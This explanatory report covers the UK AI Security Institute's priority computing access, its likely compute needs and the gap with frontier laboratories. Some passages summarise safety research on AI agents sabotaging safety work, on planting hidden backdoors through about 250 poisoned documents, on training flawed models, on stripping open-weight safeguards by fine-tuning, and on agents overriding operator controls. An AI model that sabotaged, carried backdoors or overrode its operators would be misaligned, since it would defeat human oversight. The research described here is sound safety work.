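# Priority computing access for a government AI safety institute, and whether public research bodies can keep pace with frontier laboratories

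## Safety institutes, computing power and the promise of priority

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in 10 other countries. These institutes are most concerned with models from frontier laboratories, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Testing these models and looking for ways to make them safer takes compute, the processing power, memory and networking needed to train or run AI models. The companies buy enormous amounts of compute. Governments own far less, and academics and start-ups already compete to use it.

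The UK government has responded by promising, in a policy paper on computing, to guarantee "dedicated compute access" for its institute and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. When the institute uses an hour on a shared machine, other researchers, such as those studying cancer, lose that hour. The promise raises the questions of how much priority is worth and whether a state body that has it can keep pace with the frontier laboratories. Priority could be valuable even if the institute still falls further behind each year. Falling far behind in raw compute might also matter little if the institute's work needs much less than a company's does.

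### What a safety institute does

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document, makes the case for having a state body. Companies do their own safety research, but to no common standard of quality. Ministers cannot write good policy for a technology they do not understand. Some tests also depend on knowledge that governments keep secret, such as which details matter when judging whether a model's advice would really help someone build a weapon.

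None of this makes an institute a regulator. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a contrast with American car safety, where government engineers crash cars into walls, publish the data and then prescribe standards that manufacturers have to meet. A safety institute tests models but does not prescribe standards. The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and depends on the companies' goodwill.

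The government does listen to the institute. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by de Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's two directors. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they advised him, while stating their uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

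A university laboratory's daily work is closer to an institute's, since both employ researchers who run experiments on models. But academics mostly choose their own questions and publish what they find, while institute staff work on what ministers need to know, partly in secret, and often to deadlines set by a company's release date. Those deadlines make delays in getting computing time more serious for an institute. A two-month wait sets an academic's work back by two months, but it may leave an institute unable to test a model before its release.

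### The institutes in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, growing out of a taskforce that ministers had formed earlier that year. It took its present name in February 2025 to emphasise security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund*. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and says it has over 100 technical staff. They test models before release, work on safeguards and on methods for keeping AI systems under control, and give grants to outside researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit them with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models. They also maintain Inspect, free model-testing software that several other national institutes use. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times'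 *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* describes this as a change in terminology rather than legal scope. NIST's page for the centre is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre's staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons.

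The centre has $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent director. ABC News also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. That seems to be true of its reports on how safely particular models perform, which Congress asked about in August, but in October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents override their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A House committee advanced a bill in June that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

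Canada's institute is known as CAISI too. It started in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The federal innovation department leads it and relies on researchers at the National Research Council and, through the research organisation CIFAR, in the wider academic community, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* explains.

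Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and much of the institute's early output was guidance on testing AI systems. France chose a lighter structure in 2025 with INESIA, which has no legal status of its own and coordinates existing state laboratories and the national cybersecurity agency.

How much compute these bodies could use depends on their work. Staff who write testing guides need almost none. AISI runs its own experiments, which is why priority access is such a pressing question in Britain.

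### Compute, from one chip to a linked cluster

A modern AI model is a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, with a recipe for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. Training sets the numbers. For a language model, a program feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, calculates how each number should change to make the prediction slightly better, changes them all, and repeats this with new batches of text for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question, with the numbers held fixed.

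The developers of most leading models keep the numbers that make up the model, called "weights", under their own control, and outsiders send it questions over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone with enough chips can run it and alter it by training it further.

Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and the usual chip for it is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which performs thousands of these operations at once. One such arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and engineers state the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP. (The similar word "exaflops", common in descriptions of supercomputers, is a speed: a billion billion operations per second.)

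Public machines ration their time in a different unit, the GPU-hour, which is one chip used for one hour. A researcher who uses 100 chips for 30 days has used

$$100 \times 30 \times 24 = 72{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

Turning that into FLOP requires an assumption about the chip. Suppose that each one sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a reasonable figure for a recent Nvidia chip in a well-run training job, though well below the peak speed on its specification sheet. Then the same month of work comes to

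$$72{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

An award in GPU-hours means little unless the reader knows which chip it covers, because 72,000 GPU-hours on a chip half as fast would provide half as much computation.

The number of chips also means little without knowing how they are connected. A thousand chips in one linked cluster can train a model that a thousand chips in separate offices cannot, partly because of memory. For every number in the model, a common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory to store the number itself, its latest correction and some running averages. A model with a trillion numbers therefore needs about 16 terabytes before it processes any text. On Isambard-AI, the main British public machine, each group of four chips, called a node, has about 864 gigabytes of memory. The model would need at least 19 nodes, or 76 chips,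 just to fit. Each chip would then hold a slice of the model and would have to pass its results repeatedly to the chips holding the neighbouring slices.

The other obstacle is that training happens in sequence. Each step starts from the numbers the previous step produced, so different machines cannot run different steps at the same time. A thousand chips can, however, share each step. Every chip (or group of chips, if the model is large) works out corrections from its own portion of the text, then all of them pool their corrections, update the model and start the next step together. For the trillion-number model, one set of corrections at two bytes each is 2 terabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit office connection takes nearly four and a half hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps. AI supercomputers have special networks to cut that wait to seconds or less. Engineers have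 also found ways to pool corrections less often, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

A training run that needs 720,000 GPU-hours would take 30 days on a thousand well-linked chips and 82 years on a single chip, even if the model fitted on it. In those 30 days, a thousand unlinked chips could train a thousand small models, or put a thousand separate questions to copies of one small model. Inference divides up easily because one answer rarely depends on another. Scattered chips can therefore work well for a large batch of tests even when they are useless for training one large model.

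### The AI Research Resource and Isambard-AI

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's group of public AI supercomputers. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge. Zenith, the newer of the two, replaced Dawn, which Cambridge University Hospitals says had supported over 350 research projects free of charge. Official guidance from June 2026 still lists Dawn.

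Isambard-AI opened in July 2025. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, it has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with a conventional processor, in 1,362 nodes on a fast network. Its designers intended it for large-scale training as well as inference. It ranked 11th on the TOP500 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers in November 2025, but public machines rank higher there than they would on a complete list, because companies need not enter theirs and many of the largest AI clusters do not appear. At full capacity, Isambard-AI provides about 131,000 GPU-hours a day, so the 72,000 GPU-hours in the example above would occupy the whole machine for a little over 13 hours.

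The government built the AIRR to relieve what it called an acute shortage of public compute for AI research, and it has committed to expanding capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Most users get a small share. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes one route that gives newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, or four to five chips running continuously. Small companies can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours over the same period. A route for more ambitious projects, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered up to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, or about 34 chips running continuously.

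These users apply for access, and reviewers choose among them. Companies backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme instead have dedicated access to Isambard-AI. AISI is therefore not the only body with a claim to priority over the academics, which weakens its guarantee because the machine's capacity is fixed.

### Compute, model access and staff

On its recruitment page, AISI offers applicants "priority access to top models" as well as computing resources. "Priority" here refers to model access, not supercomputers. Model access is a developer's permission to test or inspect its model, and an institute can have plenty of compute without it.

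AISI came close to that position in September 2026. The White House asked the frontier laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days. More GPU-hours at Bristol would not have helped, because the withheld models' weights were on other organisations' machines.

Computing power gives an institute some independence when a model's weights are public. AISI's researchers found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute with chips but no permission from developers could therefore still study models not very far behind the frontier, at least in that field. An institute with permission but no chips can put questions to a closed model, since the developer's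 chips run it, but it cannot retrain the model or examine its internal numbers unless the developer arranges it.

Skilled staff are the remaining need, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri call them AISI's most critical asset. AISI pays less than private companies do but has still recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Large machines are hard to use well, so Bristol's supercomputing centre lends its own specialists to the Sovereign AI companies to help them tune and scale up their work. A team that cannot keep a thousand chips busy would waste most of a grant of a million GPU-hours. An institute that has to buy compute on the open market also has less money for salaries, so part of the value of free computing time on a public machine may be that the institute can afford to hire more people.

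## Working out what the institute needs computing power for

The amount of computing time an institute should request depends on which experiments its staff plan to run and whose chips they will use. AISI is best known for testing closed models before their release, which uses almost none of its own chips. Some less visible work could use hundreds of chips for weeks. The table shows roughly how much computing each kind of work would need on chips like Isambard-AI's. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, and parameters are the numbers in a model that are set during training.

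| Work | Whose chips | How many | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed model | The developer's | None of the institute's | Days to weeks |
| Long agent tests on a closed model | The developer's, plus ordinary processors for the simulated network | Up to hundreds of simulated environments | Days to weeks |
| Hosting a very large open-weight model | The institute's | About 16 | A week or more per 10 billion tokens |
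| Fine-tuning (training a finished model further) | The institute's | 1 for a small model, 175 or more to retrain a very large one in full | Half an hour to a few days |
| Interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | The institute's, or the developer's by arrangement | A few for small models, 16 or more for very large ones | Often 100 to 200 GPU-hours per training job |
| Training small models with a known flaw | The institute's | One to dozens | About 80 GPU-hours at a billion parameters |
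| Larger training runs from scratch | The institute's | Dozens to hundreds | About 8,300 GPU-hours at 10 billion parameters |

### Testing closed models

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the human user and simulated the output of the tools the tested model called. Another model flagged suspicious transcripts, and people who read a sample of them found no real sabotage. Sonnet 4.5 is also closed, so the institute did not have to supply chips for either side of the conversation.

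More computing power would not have filled the study's gaps. The team could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. They found no sign in GPT-5's output that it suspected a test, but this is weak evidence without access to its full reasoning. In one comparison they replaced a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 with the released version because of availability problems. An institute doing this kind of work mainly needs the developer's permission, money for its fees, and a few ordinary computers to run the test software.

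### Long agent tests

An agent is a model that works in a loop with software tools. It writes a command, reads the result and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours. Testers set a token budget, the number of tokens the agent may use before they stop the test, which has a large effect on the score. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, though the evidence covers only cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14.

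McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give enough detail to calculate the maximum number of tokens a large AISI study could have used. They ran six models on five sets of tasks, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The main experiment would have used about 329 billion tokens if every attempt had reached its limit. It must have used far fewer, because most attempts stopped early, when the model either got the right answer or kept repeating itself. Without feedback on their answers, models ran out of tokens in 8% of attempts at one set of software repairs and in over a third of attempts at a set of command-line tasks. A planner who just multiplies the limits will ask for too much, so it is worth running a small pilot first.

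Larger token budgets also raise scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised success on hard mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points, though the set had only twelve problems. On medical questions, a budget about 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. Giving every test the largest budget would waste most of the extra tokens.

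The large budgets seem most worthwhile for cyber tests. AISI has 71 short hacking puzzles and gives each model five attempts at each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. That is 355 attempts and up to 17.75 billion tokens per model. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt under this limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, the 355 attempts would cost about $3,600, though newer models may cost more.

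AISI also uses a simulated company network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI gave Anthropic's model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed the attack in three of them, and its average progress was still rising when the tokens ran out. On the short puzzles, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate.

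For a closed model, the developer's chips still do most of the computation in these tests. The institute supplies the simulated computers that the agent works on, usually with a separate copy for each attempt so that agents cannot interfere with one another. Running all 355 attempts at once would take 355 copies, which mostly need ordinary processors and memory rather than GPUs. Each copy must also keep running for the whole attempt, because a crash near the end can waste tens of millions of tokens.

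### Hosting an open-weight model

With an open-weight model, the institute has to find the chips itself. CAISI, the American centre, ran DeepSeek V4 on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips. Its staff then repeated one of the developer's published tests and got matching results. This check matters because a setup mistake can look like a weakness in the model.

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters might use only 49 billion of them for any one token. Many large models reduce arithmetic this way, by choosing a few specialised blocks for each token and skipping the rest. The whole model must still stay in memory, because the next token could need any of the blocks. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, it takes up about 1.05 terabytes.

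The GPU in each Isambard-AI chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory. (The rest of a node's 864 gigabytes is slower memory attached to the conventional processors, and relying on it would delay every answer.) The smallest number of chips that can hold the model is

$$\frac{1{,}050}{96} \approx 10.9, \text{ or 11 chips}.$$

Eleven chips would leave only 6 gigabytes free, which is too little to be of much use. As a model works through a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. Suppose these take 0.1 megabytes per token, which is plausible, though the figure varies a lot between designs. A conversation of 130,000 tokens, the length at which AISI's test software starts to replace earlier turns with a summary, would then need 13 gigabytes. Sixteen chips, or four full nodes, would leave 486 gigabytes free, enough for about 37 such conversations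 at once, before subtracting the memory the serving software uses.

The next step is to estimate the running time. A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token, so 10 billion tokens need

$$10^{10} \times 2 \times 49 \times 10^{9} \approx 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Each chip can perform at most about $0.99 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work. Assume that it achieves 10% of that. This is lower than the speed of a good training run because a chip that is generating text spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. The job then takes

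$$\frac{9.8 \times 10^{20}}{0.1 \times 0.99 \times 10^{15} \times 3{,}600} \approx 2{,}750 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

or just over a week on 16 chips. At 5% of peak speed it would take 5,500 GPU-hours, and at 20% about 1,400. Ten billion tokens would cover AISI's 355 cyber attempts at an average of 28 million each.

Long conversations raise the figure, because the model also compares each new token with all the earlier ones and the calculation above leaves that out. In a standard design, the extra arithmetic per token is about

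$$4 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width} \times \text{earlier tokens},$$

where the layers are the stages that each token passes through and the width is the number of values the model uses to represent the token at each stage. With 60 layers and a width of 8,192, a token that comes after 130,000 others needs about $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ extra operations, more than twice the $0.98 \times 10^{11}$ in the basic estimate. Averaged over a conversation that grows from nothing to that length, the total is about 2.3 times the basic figure, or 6,300 GPU-hours. Many newer designs make these comparisons more cheaply. The way testers count tokens can also make the estimate too high, because an agent's software usually sends the whole conversation again at every turn, and a server that has stored its earlier results can skip most of that work.

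Keeping a model loaded on 16 GPUs for 30 days uses 11,520 GPU-hours, even if nobody queries it. An institute that hosts models only for occasional tests should load them for each test and release the GPUs afterwards.

### Fine-tuning and interpretability

Fine-tuning a model, or training it further, helps testers in two ways. It can show whether the model has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. It can also show how well an open-weight model's safeguards hold up and what the model can do without them, which an institute needs to know because anyone who downloads the model can try to train the safeguards away.

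Experiments that alter small models to test their safety guardrails need little computing power. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025), training each altered version took about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip, and all the experiments together took about 100 GPU-hours.

Fine-tuning very large models takes many chips, though often not for long. Full fine-tuning takes the same 16 bytes of memory per parameter as other training, so the 1.05-trillion-parameter model would need 16.8 terabytes, or the fast memory of 175 chips. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as running the model. At the same 10% of peak speed, training on 100 million tokens would take about 80 GPU-hours. Another method leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, which reduces the memory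 needed to much closer to that of the 16 chips used for hosting. But testing only this method could miss what a well-funded attacker might achieve. Some training methods have the model make thousands of attempts at a task and learn from the successful ones, and generating those attempts can take far more computing time than the training itself.

Interpretability researchers look for patterns in a model's internal values that explain its behaviour. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) used two small open-weight models to study methods that turn a model's internal activity into words. One set of experiments took 368 GPU-hours. Each of the larger training jobs took 96 to 192 hours on GH200 chips, the kind in Isambard-AI. The researchers call their figures a lower bound and say they probably used far more.

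These researchers may run short of storage before they run short of chips. In a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, saving one set of internal values per layer, at two bytes per value, takes about a megabyte per token. A billion tokens would fill roughly a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). A request that lists only GPU-hours could therefore leave the team without enough storage for its data.

### Training models with known flaws, and training from scratch

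To test a detection method, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. They can train a model to misbehave in certain conditions, then have a second team or an automated tool look for the problem. Fine-tuning an existing small model is often enough. But to study how a flaw gets into a model, researchers need to train one from scratch, because an existing model has already learned from text they did not choose.

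Isambard-AI has hosted two studies of this kind, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). In the first, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in models across a wide range of sizes. In the second, Geodesic Research, a non-profit group working with AISI, trained models on text that included invented stories and articles about AI. Models trained on examples of deceptive AI behaved worse, and positive examples had a strong effect even when they were only 0.1% of the text.

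Training time grows quickly with model size. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, although many companies now use far more. If a chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a model with a billion parameters takes

$$\frac{6 \times 10^{9} \times 20 \times 10^{9}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 83 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

A model with ten times as many parameters is also trained on ten times as much text, so a 10-billion-parameter model takes about 8,300 GPU-hours and a 100-billion-parameter model about 830,000. Training the larger model would occupy all of Isambard-AI for more than six days, and frontier companies' runs are larger still. Most experiments also need several runs, since researchers have to compare a flawed model with a clean one and check that the difference is not due to chance.

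Other projects at Bristol use a similar range of computing power. The University of Bristol reports that a finance team used 50,000 GPU-hours to build over 600 specialised models, or about 80 GPU-hours per model. A team building language models for Welsh, Irish and other languages of the British Isles has used more than half a million GPU-hours.

### The case for the institute's own computing power

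When an institute tests a closed model, most of the computation runs on the developer's hardware. Closed models are also the ones an institute most needs to test. On AISI's cyber tests, the most capable models have consistently been closed. An institute therefore has to justify a large request for public computing power with other kinds of work.

Confidentiality is one reason to own chips, but it applies only to some of the work. A developer could in principle read any test question that reaches its machines, including one based on secret knowledge about weapons. AISI points out that an open-weight model can run privately, without sending data back to its developer. Owning chips wouldn't hide questions that the institute sends to a closed model, however. The institute could keep supporting work private, such as grading answers or playing the human user, by giving it to an open-weight model,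 but that might make the tests worse. Souly and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.5 to run their tests because it did best in early trials, even though they were also testing Sonnet 4.5 itself.

Speed matters more when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because the developer cannot take them back afterwards. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The 2,750 GPU-hours in the hosting example take a week on 16 chips but less than two days on 64, which could run four copies of the model. An institute that has to spend a week finding chips loses most of that advantage.

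Some experiments would also be hard to run on a company's machines, because a developer may not want customers training its model to misbehave or removing its safeguards, even for research. Companies do sometimes help with such work, but a company that lends its models for part of a project may not be willing to host all of it. Anthropic took part in the study of malicious text, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a Geodesic Research project, used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate text and grade answers. But the Geodesic team says the work was possible only because AISI gave it access to Isambard-AI.

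The need to control how models are trained is probably the best argument for public computing power, because access through a developer's interface cannot replace that control. Public computing power also lets an institute study questions that a company would rather it did not. The grant terms in Isambard-AI's project description already include support for research on frontier risks, "particularly AI safety".

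### From a research plan to a yearly request

The planner should start by removing every experiment that runs on a developer's chips, since its cost belongs in the budget for model access. For each remaining one, the basic sum is

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \text{runs} \times \text{chips per run} \times \text{hours per run} \times \text{allowance for failures}.$$

The allowance is the hardest part to judge. The project behind *IADR* (2026), a paper on using AI to simulate how surfaces move, used about 284 GPU-hours for the training runs it reports and more than 2,900 in total. The rest went on failed runs, trying out designs and tuning rival methods. This suggests that doubling the estimate for a new line of research could be too little, although one project in another field cannot set the figure for safety research, and a tenfold allowance would be far too much for a routine hosting job. A pilot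 would help, and the 10,000 GPU-hours that UKRI, the UK's public research funder, awards to short projects would be about right for one.

The planner should then separate steady use from short peaks. Here is a made-up plan for one year, using the estimates above.

| Work | Assumptions | GPU-hours | Chips at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: one large open-weight model always loaded | 16 chips all year | 140,000 | 16 |
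| Steady: ten interpretability or small fine-tuning projects | 1,000 hours each, tripled for pilots and failures | 30,000 | 3 or 4 on average |
| Peak: tests of six new open-weight models | 6,300 hours each, with long conversations | 38,000 | 64 for four days each time |
| Peak: full fine-tuning of two very large models | Two days each, with room for several versions | 25,000 | 256 |
| Peak: ten training runs at 10 billion parameters | 8,300 hours each, doubled for pilots and failures | 167,000 | 512 for two weeks |

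The total is 400,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of what Isambard-AI could provide in a year. It is within the 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours that a single project can request through UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a route for scientific work such as fusion and medical research. Spread evenly over the year, it is enough to run about 46 GPUs continuously.

However, a constant supply of 46 chips would not be enough for the plan. The full fine-tuning would not fit on them, and tests of a new model would take nearly six days instead of four, even if all other work stopped. Reserving 512 chips all year would cover every peak but would require about 4.5 million GPU-hours, 11 times what the plan uses.

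Some peaks are also more flexible than others. The ten training runs need 512 chips only if the institute wants the results in two weeks; on 64 chips they would take about 15 weeks. The fine-tuning needs all 256 chips at once but can usually wait for a quiet weekend. Tests of a new open-weight model need fewer chips, but the developer sets the date and may give only a few days' notice. A useful request would give the yearly total and, for each peak, the number of chips needed, how long it lasts and how long it can wait.

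## Measuring the gap between public machines and frontier laboratories

The institute could finish the hypothetical plan's 400,000 GPU-hours in about three days if it had the whole of Isambard-AI. OpenAI had enough chips at the end of 2025 to finish them in about 14 minutes. OpenAI's lead is roughly 320 to 1 by this measure, but the companies' lead is as low as 30 to 1 in other reasonable comparisons. In the table, an H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and the assumed exchange rate is $1.33 to the pound.

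| What is compared | Public side | Company side | Company's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training run | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP (all of Isambard-AI for 90 days) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, 2025) | 30 times |
| Chips in one machine | 5,448 (Isambard-AI) | 200,000 (Colossus, March 2025) | 37 times |
| Yearly spending | Over £300 million (AIRR, planned for 2029) | About $50 billion (OpenAI, 2026) | About 125 times |
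| Power of one site | Under 5 megawatts (Isambard-AI) | 1,037 megawatts (New Carlisle, November 2026) | Over 200 times |
| Total computing speed | About 5,400 H100-equivalents (Isambard-AI) | 1.74 million H100-equivalents (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 320 times |

### Chips, speed, power and money

Comparing machines by chip count works only when their chips are similar. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) reported that Colossus, the largest machine they knew of, had 200,000 chips. It belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and used Nvidia H100s and H200s, which are similar enough to the GPUs in Isambard-AI for a fair comparison. For Google's newest chips, a raw count would miss more than half of the computing power. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, and *Our latest work*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on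 AI, puts their combined computing power at 2 million H100-equivalents.

Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for differences in chip performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many H100-equivalents each of five frontier laboratories was using at the end of 2025: 1.74 million at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, about 1 million at Meta's laboratory and 615,000 at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The estimates are rough. DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, because it is unclear how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and the rest of its business. Even the low estimate for SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, is about 100 times the capacity of Isambard-AI.

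These totals include the chips used to answer customers' questions, and Isambard-AI has far less of that work to do. Epoch AI estimates that research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Counting only that half reduces OpenAI's lead from 320 times to about 160 times.

Figures for electrical power are often easier to find than chip counts. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time only as power, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. For single sites, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, at about 946. But newer chips do more computation per watt, so OpenAI's computing speed roughly quadrupled each year while its power roughly tripled. In the same month that Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle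 first for power, it called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre in a comparison of computing capacity.

Comparisons of sites by power also depend on what each figure includes. Epoch AI's ranking counts only the computing equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. For Isambard-AI, the University of Bristol puts cooling at only about 6%.

Spending shows how fast the gap is likely to change, since money committed this year buys next year's chips. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) puts the public machine's cost at over £300 million for five to six years of service, including power and staff, or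 £50 million to £60 million a year. OpenAI's 2026 budget is over 600 times as large as that annual cost. This ratio is bigger than the one for computing speed partly because OpenAI's 2026 money pays for a much larger fleet than it had at the end of 2025, and partly because OpenAI rents nearly all its chips at prices that include the owner's profit.

Much larger sums appear in the news. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the biggest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion the previous quarter. These sums are a poor guide to the laboratories' computing power, because some of the money goes on leases and power contracts for later years, and much of the rest buys chips for other customers. According to Epoch AI, the leading laboratories together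 probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### What "AI exaFLOPS" count

The British government measures its machines in "AI exaFLOPS". Under its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the AIRR would grow from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. The roadmap does not specify what kind of arithmetic the unit counts.

The kind of arithmetic matters because the same machine runs faster when its chips store each number in fewer bits. Simulations of the climate or of a nuclear reactor usually need 64 bits to keep small errors from building up. AI models tolerate much less precise numbers, so developers train them mostly in 16-bit and increasingly in 8-bit arithmetic.

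| How Isambard-AI's speed is counted | ExaFLOPS |
|---|---|
| 64-bit, for scientific simulation | About 0.25 |
| 16-bit, at 40% of peak, as in a well-run training job | 2.2 |
| 16-bit, peak | 5.4 |
| 8-bit, peak | 10.8 |
| Advertised "AI exaFLOPS" | 21 |

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues describe the 21 exaFLOPS as 8-bit performance, but 5,448 GPUs of this type reach only about half that in ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. The doubling probably comes from "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications if enough of the model's numbers are zero in a regular pattern. Chip makers often advertise the doubled speed, though most training runs cannot use it. Pilz and colleagues leave this doubling out of their figures.

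Mixing these units can hide most of the gap. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus's 16-bit speed at about 200 exaFLOPS, which is less than 10 times Isambard-AI's advertised 21 exaFLOPS but about 37 times its 16-bit peak of 5.4 exaFLOPS.

The 2030 target has the same problem. Some newer chips offer 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 8-bit and useful for running some trained models. If the government counts its new machines in 4-bit and its old ones in 8-bit, part of the twentyfold increase will come only from the change of units. Someone checking progress towards 420 should ask for the 16-bit peak without sparsity, and preferably the speed of a real training job too.

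### How long Isambard-AI would need for a frontier training run

The time a training run takes is its size divided by the speed of the machine:

$$\text{days} = \frac{\text{size of the run in FLOP}}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times 86{,}400}$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips has a 16-bit peak of about $0.99 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second. A large training run might achieve 40% of that, which is also the share that Pilz and colleagues assume. The whole machine then sustains

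$$5{,}448 \times 0.99 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 2.16 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP per second},$$

or about $1.86 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a day.

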